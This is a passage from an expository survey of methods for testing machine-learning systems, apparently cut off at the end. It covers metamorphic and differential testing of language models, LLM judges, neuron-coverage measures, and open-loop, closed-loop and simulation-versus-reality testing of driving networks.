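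Their tool has 20 relations of this kind. It rewrites a problem in formal logic, where it can guarantee that the meaning stays the same, and then uses a language model to translate the result back into English. On 3,091 pairs of problems, six models gave contradictory answers at rates from 20.84% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.44% (DeepSeek Reasoner). GPT-5.2 solved 73% of the original problems, but it solved both the original and the rewritten version only 57% of the time. Its contradiction rate fell from 26.76% to 18.57% when the prompt included worked examples, so part of the inconsistency depends on the prompt. Stronger models than these six are now available.

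Some of the rewritten problems are also very unlike ordinary English. A second paper titled *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes a model that accepted the conclusion that a large complex lies southeast of Baku, then rejected the same conclusion when it was rewritten as a double negative. The model did contradict itself, but the rewritten conclusion included the phrase "x bears relation SoutheastOf to baku", which few users would write.

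Cho and colleagues tested a wider range of language tasks. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models. The average violation rate was 18%. They checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

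Most of the false alarms came from changing the input too much or too little. One relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but in a question about Chile it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not understand either. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. When asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model can correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and the tool may count this as a contradiction.

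Metamorphic tests also miss any mistake that a model makes consistently. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the models gave the same wrong answer to both versions of 14% to 22% of the problems. Cho and colleagues had labels for their original inputs, so they could count the errors that the relations missed. The models got about 37% of the original inputs wrong, and the relations flagged little more than a quarter of these. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, usually because the model got the altered input wrong. Checking answers against labels therefore catches more faults when labels are available, but metamorphic tests can still find some that this check misses.

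### Comparing several models

When several models do the same job, a tester can use differential testing, as for frameworks, to look for inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose the insurer has three models that all approve a €400 dental claim. The tester raises the amount a little at a time, and at €430 two models approve the claim while the third refers it to a clerk. If the claim has only one right decision, at least one model is wrong.

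*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a tool that automates this search for neural networks. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the tool changes inputs to produce as many disagreements as possible and activate more of the networks' neurons. The user limits the changes so that the inputs remain realistic.

Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong, and the majority may be mistaken. A disagreement can also be a false alarm. For example, two driving models may steer around a parked car at slightly different angles that are both safe.

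Like comparing libraries, this method misses mistakes that all the models share. If three models each got 5% of claims wrong independently, all three would be wrong on only about one claim in 8,000. But the insurer's models all learned from the same clerks' decisions, so a clerk's habitual mistake will probably appear in all of them.

### Behavioural tests

Testers can also write inputs simple enough that they know the answers in advance. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, organises such tests by capability, such as handling negation, names or changes over time. For each capability, a tester can write three types of test. Here is how they might look for a model that classifies customers' comments as positive or negative:

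| Type of test | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The clerk was not helpful." | Negative |
| Invariance | Change "Anna was helpful" to "Maria was helpful" | The same as before |
| Directional expectation | Add "I waited three weeks" to a comment | No more positive than before |

The first type provides labels with little effort. A tester can use a template such as "The [person] was not [good quality]" to generate hundreds of sentences that should all be negative. If the model gets 40% of them wrong, the developers know that it has trouble with negation, which they could not learn from a single accuracy figure. The other two types are metamorphic relations.

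Templates cause false alarms when they produce odd or ambiguous sentences. "The clerk was not perfect" fits the template, but it could come from a satisfied customer. Invariance tests can also cause false alarms. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the score. The tests also cover only the capabilities someone thought to include.

### Language models as judges

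A team can use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade free text. For example, the insurer could give the judge a refused claim, the relevant policy clause and the draft letter, and ask whether the letter states the right reason and explains how to appeal. The judge might return "fail" because the letter has no deadline for appeals.

LLM judges have well-known biases that can reverse a decision about which version to release. When they compare two answers, the order can affect their choice, and they tend to favour longer answers and sometimes text from their own model. A metamorphic relation can expose the effect of order, because swapping the two answers should not change which one the judge prefers. If the judge picks the first answer in both orders, the tester can record a tie. To detect the other two biases, the team has to compare the judge's grades with people's grades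 on a sample.

Model judges can raise many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check whether their rewritten problems had kept their meaning. It flagged 54 of 360 violations as doubtful, but people who examined those 54 found a real change of meaning in only four. One more violation came from a misread output, so the researchers put their test's false alarm rate at 1.38%. The true rate may be higher, since they describe hand checks only for the problems the judge flagged.

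### When are there enough tests?

With these substitutes a team can generate tests without end, so it needs some way to decide when to stop. One candidate is *neuron coverage*, which DeepTest tries to raise. More exactly, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test:

NC(T) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T }| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T the set of tests, and out(n, x) the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a tiny network has four neurons and the insurer runs two claims through it:

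| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claim B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, claim A activates neuron 1 and claim B activates neuron 2, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, neuron 3 also counts and coverage rises to 75%. The threshold has a large effect in real networks too. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured average coverage across eight networks before altering any images. It was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

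*Surprise adequacy* measures how different a test input is from the training data, as the network represents them. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the idea is that good tests should be surprising compared with the training set. One version takes the distance between the new input's pattern of neuron outputs and that of the nearest training example of the predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If the model approves a claim that is 2 units from the nearest approved claim in the training data, and that training claim is 4 units from the nearest referred one, the surprise is 0.5. If the new claim were 6 units from the same training claim, the surprise would be 1.5.

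To turn these scores into a coverage measure, testers divide a range of surprise scores into equal parts and calculate the percentage of parts that contain at least one test's score. If the range from 0 to 2 is divided into ten parts, tests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 1.5 fall into two of them, so coverage is 20%.

*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether tests can detect faults. The tester makes deliberately faulty copies of a model, called mutants, and counts how many the tests detect, or "kill". The insurer could train one copy on data with some labels switched and another with a badly chosen setting. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), the standard test set for an image classifier detected only 44 of 101 mutants. A version with slightly altered images, on which the original model's predictions stayed the same, detected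 46. The result depends on how closely the mutants resemble developers' real mistakes, and training many copies takes a lot of computing.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by generating 2,095 sets of 100 images. They used standard methods for making *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes chosen to make a model fail, and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the model. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As they increased the reward for coverage, the average share of images that fooled the model fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

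The year before, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had suggested why earlier results looked better. Tools that appeared to find faults by raising coverage were also searching for adversarial examples, and that search probably found most of the faults.

Defenders of coverage responded with better measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, 2020) focus on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions. Yuan, Pang and Wang (*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, 2021) accept that the older measures are weak indicators of a test set's quality, and propose measuring how widely the outputs of each layer vary together.

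Kim and colleagues object that this newer score can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one test set changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop adding tests.

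Kim and colleagues also partly defend coverage. They say it was never meant to be the same as finding faults, since a test set of only strange images may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. So they think a weak correlation with adversarial success doesn't prove that coverage is useless. This is a fair objection to experiments that count only adversarial examples as faults, but developers still need evidence that higher coverage leads to fewer failures of some kind. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing measures on many types of fault, preferably real ones.

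### Flaws in the research

In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) asked how reliable the experiments behind such methods are. They collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the 30 that appeared in leading software engineering venues. They checked these 30 for ten flaws and found at least three in each.

| Flaw | Papers with the flaw, out of those it could affect |
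|---|---|
| Used outdated models | 7 of 30 |
| Tested robustness only on models without protection against adversarial examples | 22 of 24 |
| Trained models without adding altered copies of the data, or didn't mention doing so | 12 of 14 |
| Left training settings untuned, or didn't mention tuning them | 12 of 14 |
| Judged success by an unsuitable measure, such as neuron coverage | 16 of 30 |
| Evaluated retrained models on the inputs used to make the new training data | 7 of 9 |
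| Made no comparison with common evaluation methods | 22 of 30 |
| Didn't check whether extra training alone explained the improvement | 7 of 9 |
| Retrained without adding altered copies of the data | 6 of 9 |
| Didn't compare the method with training on adversarial examples | 8 of 8 |

The researchers then measured how much these flaws can matter, using six image classifiers and the measures from six popular testing tools. Leakage had a large effect. One classifier, retrained using neuron coverage, scored 95.2% on the inputs from which its new training data was derived and 88.0% on separate inputs.

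Some improvements came entirely from extra training. Another classifier's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.5% after more training on its original data, but fell to 86.0% when part of the data was selected using neuron coverage. Weak attacks also made models look safer than they were. After retraining guided by neuron coverage, a third classifier got 67.9% of images right under a simple attack but only 23.8% under a strong one. Ordinary training on adversarial examples raised accuracy under the strong attack to 36.6%.

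Ghamizi and colleagues also divided 1,000 images into 40 groups and checked whether each measure identified the groups with the most errors. On ordinary images, neuron coverage tended to be higher in groups with fewer errors, the opposite of what a tester would want. The distance-based version of surprise adequacy did much better, and its correlations with accuracy were between −0.79 and −0.93. On images with blur, brightness changes and similar damage, which are closer to a shift in real conditions, its correlations were only −0.04 to −0.40.

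These experiments show that the flaws can change a conclusion, but not how many of the 30 papers reached a wrong one, because the researchers did not repeat the original studies. The experiments also used only one collection of small images.

### Adequacy measures for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They compared changes to the text that made a model fail with similar changes that did not. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. If coverage responded to faults, the changes that caused failures should have raised it much more than the others, but the difference averaged only 0.32%. Coverage was a better indicator of variety, rising with a more varied set of inputs in 26 of 33 comparisons.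 The models date from 2018 to 2023, and measuring every neuron takes far more computing in today's larger ones.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures how well tests cover the instructions instead of the network. When a language model writes code from a description, the measure estimates which of the description's requirements the tests check. One example asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty program omits the last rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of it and pass, so code coverage is 100%, but neither checks the missing rule.

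To find such gaps, a language model estimates how well each test *T* fits the full list of requirements *R*. The tool then makes the model pay more attention to one requirement R<sub>i</sub>, and counts it as covered if

H(T | R with extra attention to R<sub>i</sub>) − H(T | R) < τ

H measures how surprising the test is to the model, and τ is a threshold of zero or less. A test covers a requirement if focusing on that requirement makes the test less surprising. On two sets of programming problems, tests generated with this guidance found 49% and 57% of the faults, while tests guided by code coverage found 18% and 24%.

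This gain is much larger than the one Ren and colleagues found for neuron coverage, but it concerns short programs with written requirements, and a team can't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. Neither group compared its measure with failures in live use, so a high score on either is not yet evidence that users will see fewer failures.

### From a fault to a failure rate

One confirmed violation is enough to prove that a model has a fault. To estimate how often the fault will affect users, the developers also need to know how often similar inputs occur:

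P(failure) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k) · P(failure | k)

Here *k* stands for a kind of input, and each input belongs to exactly one kind. Suppose the insurer's model misreads 25% of claims that contain a double negative. If one claim in 1,000 contains a double negative, this fault will affect one claim in 4,000. If one claim in five does, it will affect one in 20. The tests give 25% in both cases, but only if the testers' double negatives resemble the customers'. The insurer has to use real claims to find out how common double negatives are, but it can count them without knowing the right decision on any claim.

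## Does a model that passes alone work inside a running system?

The insurer's model can get one claim wrong without affecting the next, because customers write their claims without knowing what the model has just decided. A steering model's mistakes, however, affect the images it receives next. A closed-loop test can show this effect, but an *open-loop* test can't, because it gives the model the same recorded images whatever the model does.

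### How small errors add up

A simplified model shows what an open-loop test can miss. Let *y*<sub>t</sub> be the car's distance from the centre of its lane after step *t*. At each step, the network's steering error moves the car a further distance *b* to the side, and the network corrects a share *k* of the distance it is already off:

y<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k) · y<sub>t</sub> + b

If the network never corrects itself, *k* is zero and the car eventually leaves the lane, however small *b* is. If it does correct itself, the car's distance from the centre settles at *b*/*k*. Suppose two networks each let the car drift by 1 cm per step. If one corrects 2% of the distance each step, its car settles 50 cm from the centre. If the other corrects only 0.5%, its car would settle 2 metres from the centre, but it leaves the lane before it gets there.

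Recordings of a careful human driver nearly always show the road from the middle of the lane. Testers can use these recordings to measure *b* but can learn almost nothing from them about *k*, so both networks could get the same open-loop score.

### Ninety simulated drives

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test give different results. They used three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a 2016 competition held by the online school Udacity. They described the road, weather, vehicles and surroundings with 32 attributes, then generated 90 scenarios, enough to cover every possible pair of attribute values.

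The open-loop result was the average size of the network's steering errors on simulated images. The closed-loop result was the simulated car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

To compare an angle with a distance, the researchers needed a pass mark for each. They let the car pass the closed-loop test if it stayed within about a metre of the centre. They then worked out what steering error would take it a metre off course at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time. If it travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees away from the right direction, it ends up

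22.5 m × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 m

to one side. A network therefore passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees.

This mark may be too lenient, because the calculation assumes the car's direction is wrong by a fixed amount. If the front wheels stay turned by 2.5 degrees, the car follows a curve and the error in its direction keeps growing. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles would then be about 4 metres off course after 22.5 metres, and an error of 0.6 degrees would put it a metre off over the same distance. In one scenario, a network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image in the open-loop test, but in the closed loop its car went more than 1.5 metres off centre.

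| Network | Closed-loop failures among open-loop passes | Closed-loop failures among open-loop failures | All closed-loop failures | Scenarios where the tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 of 53 | 36 of 37 | 76 of 90 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 57 of 75 | 15 of 15 | 72 of 90 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 53 of 66 | 23 of 24 | 76 of 90 | 60.0% |

In nearly all of the disagreements, a network passed the open-loop test and then failed in the closed loop. Only two were the reverse. Both results were very close to the pass marks, and the researchers found that the car had stayed within its limit only because the road was short.

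An open-loop pass was weak evidence of safe driving. Autumn failed in the closed loop in 75% of the scenarios it had passed in the open loop, compared with 84% of all scenarios. Open-loop failures look like much stronger evidence of unsafe driving, since 97% of them were followed by closed-loop failures, but that figure is high partly because Autumn failed most scenarios in the closed loop anyway.

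To see why, suppose a better network drives unsafely in only 10% of scenarios. Autumn passed the open-loop test in 13 of the 14 scenarios that it drove safely, and in 40 of the 76 that it didn't. If those rates also held for the better network, its chance of driving unsafely would fall from 10% to about 6% after an open-loop pass, and rise to only about 42% after an open-loop failure. Most open-loop failures would therefore be false alarms. These figures are rough because Autumn drove safely in only 14 scenarios.

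The study has other limits. It used a single simulator, and the networks had learned from real video. Chauffeur in particular made larger errors on simulated images than on real ones. The researchers also chose the pass marks themselves. They report that halving the open-loop mark to 1.25 degrees changes the counts, but that the open-loop test still misses many of the closed-loop failures.

### Can a team skip some of the simulations?

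Simulating one scenario could take up to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which the open-loop result would be enough. They searched in three steps:

1. They used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to find the attributes most closely related to whether the tests agreed. It picked six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
2. They generated more scenarios that varied these attributes, and ran a program that learns if-then rules from examples.
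3. They added scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

The best rule for predicting agreement, which covered Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right 71% of the time. A team that relied on it to skip simulations would get the wrong result in more than a quarter of those scenarios. The best rule for predicting disagreement was right 95% of the time and covered Autumn on curved roads, so a team testing Autumn would know to simulate every curve.

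The rules did not carry over from one network to another. For Chauffeur, a curved road predicted that the two tests would agree, because Chauffeur steered badly on curves in both, but this rule was only 55% accurate. A team would have to repeat the search for each new network. The whole study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, so the search could easily take more time than it saved.

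Ul Haq and colleagues expect open-loop tests to be enough when the model's outputs don't affect its inputs, as in a system that warns the driver but doesn't steer. They didn't test this, but it follows from their explanation of the disagreements, since errors can't build up without that feedback.

### Better open-loop scores

Another approach is to look for an open-loop score that predicts driving more accurately. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks and had them drive in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. They then measured how strongly various open-loop scores correlated with the share of trips each network completed. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

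The usual score, the average squared steering error, had a correlation of only 0.39. Two of the networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, in a town they had not seen in training, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%.

Better test data improved the correlation most. Adding images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. These side views resemble what a car sees once it has turned off course, so they test whether the network steers back. In the simplified model above, they provide information about *k*. Adding disturbances to the recorded driver's steering had a similar but smaller effect, with a correlation of 0.54.

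A team that has only ordinary recordings can change the formula instead. The average absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than the squared error does, had a correlation of 0.61. Sorting the angles into left, straight and right and counting wrong answers gave 0.65. The *thresholded relative error*, at 0.64, did almost as well. It is the share of images for which

|â − a| ≥ 0.1 · |a|

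where *a* is the correct angle and *â* the network's. In a bend that needs 10 degrees of steering, an error counts from 1 degree upwards, while on a nearly straight stretch that needs 1 degree, it counts from a tenth of a degree. In 12 comparisons between differently trained networks, this score picked out the best driver 10 times, compared with 6 for the squared error.

Errors of 2 degrees make a car wobble along its lane if they alternate between left and right, but take it off the road if they are always to the left. The average size of the error is the same in both cases. The researchers tried to tell them apart by adding up the errors over successive images, but this did not improve the correlation.

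### A replication with a different result

Another group, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), challenged the finding that the two kinds of test often give conflicting results. Their paper, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment. That version, described in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), had two networks and 50 scenarios. Stocco's team trained the same two designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track and to drive a simulated copy of it.

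One of their two main objections to the original comparison was that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot's own drive through the scenario. Once the network's car began to drift, its images differed from those on the autopilot's drive, so the autopilot's angles were no longer correct for them.

The other objection was that averaging over a whole drive can hide a short burst of bad steering. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 degree for 57 seconds and then by 10 degrees for the last 3 seconds before the car leaves the road. Its average error is 1.45 degrees, well below the 2.5-degree mark.

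Stocco and colleagues therefore measured the error only over the 63 images from the three seconds before each failure. For each image, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering angle there as the right answer. With these changes, the two kinds of test mostly agreed, both in simulation and on the physical track. In most of the failed drives, they could see the errors accumulating before the failure.

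This is good evidence that bad steering precedes a crash and that an average can hide it. It is less useful to a team that wants to avoid closed-loop tests, because the team can't identify the three seconds before a failure until the car has failed. The images also came from a drive that the network itself steered, whereas an ordinary open-loop test uses recordings of someone else driving.

The successful and failing test drives were also easy to tell apart, because the images had added noise, blur, fog or similar damage in every failing lap and in no successful one. Agreement might be lower for borderline cases, such as light fog in which a car barely stays on the track.

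### Newer driving models

Autumn and its rivals only steer. Newer *end-to-end* models also control speed and have to deal with junctions and traffic, so they can fail in more ways. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether Codevilla's scores still worked for such models. They tested 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar). The versions drove 36 routes in CARLA with an average length of 1.5 km, and the researchers calculated a driving score:

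DS = (1/N) · Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub> · P<sub>i</sub>

R<sub>i</sub> is the percentage of route *i* that the car completed, and P<sub>i</sub> is a factor that falls with each collision or traffic offence. A car that completes 80% of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 40 on that route.

Codevilla's two best formulas did worse here. The correlation with the driving score was 0.56 for the thresholded relative error and only 0.22 for the left, straight or right version. Aich and colleagues suggest that the formulas did better in 2018 because that test used a simple town and ignored collisions and offences.

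They also point out that recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so a plain average mainly reflects easy moments. In an earlier experiment they cite, a simple model with no vision was competitive on a benchmark that used open-loop scores.

Their remedy is to give more weight to images on which the network is unsure. They run the network several times on each image, switching off random parts of it each time, and calculate the variance *u*<sub>i</sub> of its answers. The weighted error is the average of

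u<sub>i</sub><sup>γ</sup> · L(a<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>i</sub>)

where L is an ordinary error measure and γ controls how much the uncertainty counts. A combination of such errors reached a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best of the older measures. When the researchers estimated the uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

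With a correlation of 0.69, the measure accounts for about half of the variation in driving scores (0.69² = 0.48). That may be enough to discard the worst candidates, but it would often rank two similar ones in the wrong order. The correlation may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned the measure's weights and all 82 versions belong to one family. When they drove a small real car over longer routes, the plain average error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

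NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It starts from real recordings and simulates the next few seconds, but the other road users don't react to the car. Aich and colleagues found that its scores matched closed-loop driving results less well in CARLA than in earlier tests on a different simulator. They think this is probably because the other road users don't react.

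Open-loop scores have predicted driving outcomes better for systems made of separate modules. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared 16 object detectors on the same 36 routes, and every open-loop measure of detection quality correlated highly with driving outcomes. These systems have a separate planner that decides where the car goes, and it can probably steer the car back to its route after a detection error, which would stop the error from growing. However, the result is about choosing between detectors, and doesn't guarantee that a team can predict when one of them will cause a crash.

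### A full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and a modular system that used lidar. They ran both on a Volkswagen Passat, driving at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They first altered recorded sensor data using 72 methods, such as adding rain, blur or random noise. Then, while the car was driving, they altered the live data using the methods that ran fast enough.

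For the camera network, the open-loop test correctly identified some of the worst disturbances. The five with the highest average error that could run on the car all caused failures at three or more of their five strengths. The results for milder disturbances were much less consistent:

| Disturbance to the camera image | Average squared error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at full strength |
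| Changed contrast (histogram equalisation) | 0.65 | Completed the route at full strength, with jerky steering |
| Blur, as if through uneven glass | 0.23 | Oversteered and failed at the three highest strengths |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges | 0.10 | Collided at full strength, 96% of the way along |

Averages again hid brief mistakes. All but one of the camera disturbances changed the network's steering by at least a sixth of a turn of the wheel on at least one image, including disturbances whose average error was close to zero. The car can recover from such a jerk on an empty straight road, but it may not have room to do so beside a parked car.

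The lidar system had similar mismatches, even though it was modular. Randomly removing laser points reduced the detector to 74% of its usual detections on average, but the car completed the route. Impulse noise reduced it only to 96%, but the car failed at every noise strength.

Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that the system sometimes lost parked cars for a moment and then detected them again. They think this kept the planner from settling on a path. The number of detections can be the same whether a car flickers in and out or disappears for a single stretch, so a high count may hide the problem.

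The study included 119 runs on the road, about one for each combination of disturbance and strength tested there. Some of the individual mismatches may therefore be due to chance, and telling which disturbances are reliably dangerous would require repeated runs.

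## Do simulated results carry over to real roads and real users?

Researchers ran most of these closed-loop tests in simulators. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that a company using only road tests would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that its cars cause about as few deaths as human drivers. But a simulator only approximates roads, sensors and cars. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the *reality gap*.

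The gap between simulation and reality can mislead a team in two ways. If the simulated world is too easy, the team gains false confidence, because the system passes tests it would fail on the road. If the simulation has flaws, the team gets false alarms and looks for faults the real car doesn't have.

### From simulation to the road

Engineers can replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones in steps:

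| Type of test | Car's motion | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives around an empty space while its software receives images from a simulator. A tracking system measures the car's position and the simulator moves a virtual car to match, so the next image shows the view from the car's new position. In a mixed-reality test, the car uses its own camera, and a program draws extra objects into the picture, such as a virtual pedestrian that the car can brake for.

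The reality gap has several parts. The *perception gap* is the difference between what simulated and real sensors record in the same situation. For example, a simulated image may lack the noise of a real one. The *actuation gap* is the difference between how simulated and real cars move in response to the same commands. Both contribute to the *behaviour gap*, the difference in what the driving system does, such as avoiding an obstacle in simulation but hitting it in reality. A vehicle-in-the-loop test largely removes the actuation gap, and mixed reality narrows the perception gap as well.

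### One small car, four types of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared all four types of test on two driving systems, using a small radio-controlled car and a virtual copy of it. The first system was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and had been trained on nearly 180,000 images of real driving. The second was a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

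The easy course had obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room that was not used in the network's training. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle.

| Course and system | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, each system | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
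| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation overstated the end-to-end network's failures on the hard course. It understated the modular system's failures on the same course and the end-to-end network's failures in the new room. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time. The modular system's collisions in mixed reality also happened at the same spot as its real ones, whereas in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests it failed at a different obstacle.

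The end-to-end results on the hard course suggest that perception mattered more than actuation. The simulator modelled the car's motion badly, making left turns about 45% too tight. Using a real car corrected this, but the network still failed all five runs. It succeeded only when it received real images, which is plausible for a network trained on them. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

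The modular system let the researchers test the cause directly by bypassing the depth sensor and giving the planner the exact position of each obstacle. Real-world failures on the hard course fell from four in eight runs to none. The simulated system had never failed there because its sensor data were ideal, while the real sensor detected some obstacles too late.

The counts are rough because each case had only three to eight runs. A system that fails half the time could easily fail two or six times in eight runs, so the exact match between mixed reality and real driving was partly luck. The researchers also note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the perception gap. The car averaged only about 0.6 metres per second in the tests of its motion, and the actuation gap could matter much more for a full-size car braking on a wet motorway.

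### How often do results match?

An earlier experiment with a similar car included many more conditions. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had three steering networks drive 642 laps, half in simulation and half on a physical track. In most laps, the researchers added noise, blur, fog or similar distortions to the camera images.

The researchers compared 285 pairs of laps driven with damaged camera images, one in simulation and one in reality. Both laps in a pair used the same network and the same kind and strength of damage. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. With adversarial alterations, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs and worse in reality in none. The researchers think the natural variation in real images makes these precisely calculated changes less effective.

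Comparing only the networks' steering would have missed part of the gap between simulation and reality. On undamaged images, the difference in steering angles was not statistically significant, but the difference in the cars' positions in the lane was.

The researchers also looked for a way to decide which simulated passes to check on the track. Of the 86 tests that the cars passed in simulation, they failed 25 on the track. If the team had repeated only the tests in which the network's steering predictions were unusually uncertain, judging by their variance as Aich and colleagues did, it would have run 42 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. In all four failures it missed, the car left the track and could not return. Uncertainty is therefore a good way to choose which tests to run first, but skipping the others could leave serious failures undetected.

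### When simulators disagree

Simulators can also give contradictory results. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with one car on a straight road and one person crossing it. In each simulator, a search program varied speeds and positions to produce 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

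The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. Of the 236 failures from Pro-SiVIC, 212 recurred in PreScan, but only 78 of the 229 from PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the 151 that didn't recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, even though they started from equivalent positions at the same speeds. The only clear pattern common to both simulators was that the system missed pedestrians when the car was going faster than about 72 km/h.

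An engineer using PreScan alone might have spent weeks on failures that Pro-SiVIC would not have reproduced. But the team didn't compare either simulator with a real car, so the experiment can't show which one was right.

One response is to focus on failures that occur in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built MultiSim, which runs each test road in two simulators at once and searches for roads on which the car fails in both. They counted a failure as valid if it did not depend on the simulator. Of the failures MultiSim found, 70% were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

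This saves engineers from chasing the quirks of one simulator, but the definition of a valid failure assumes that simulators don't have the same flaws. If several simulators all supply ideal sensor data, none of them will reveal a fault like the small car's late detection of obstacles. And when only one simulator models a sensor well, the failures that appear only in that simulator may be the ones that matter for safety.

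### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

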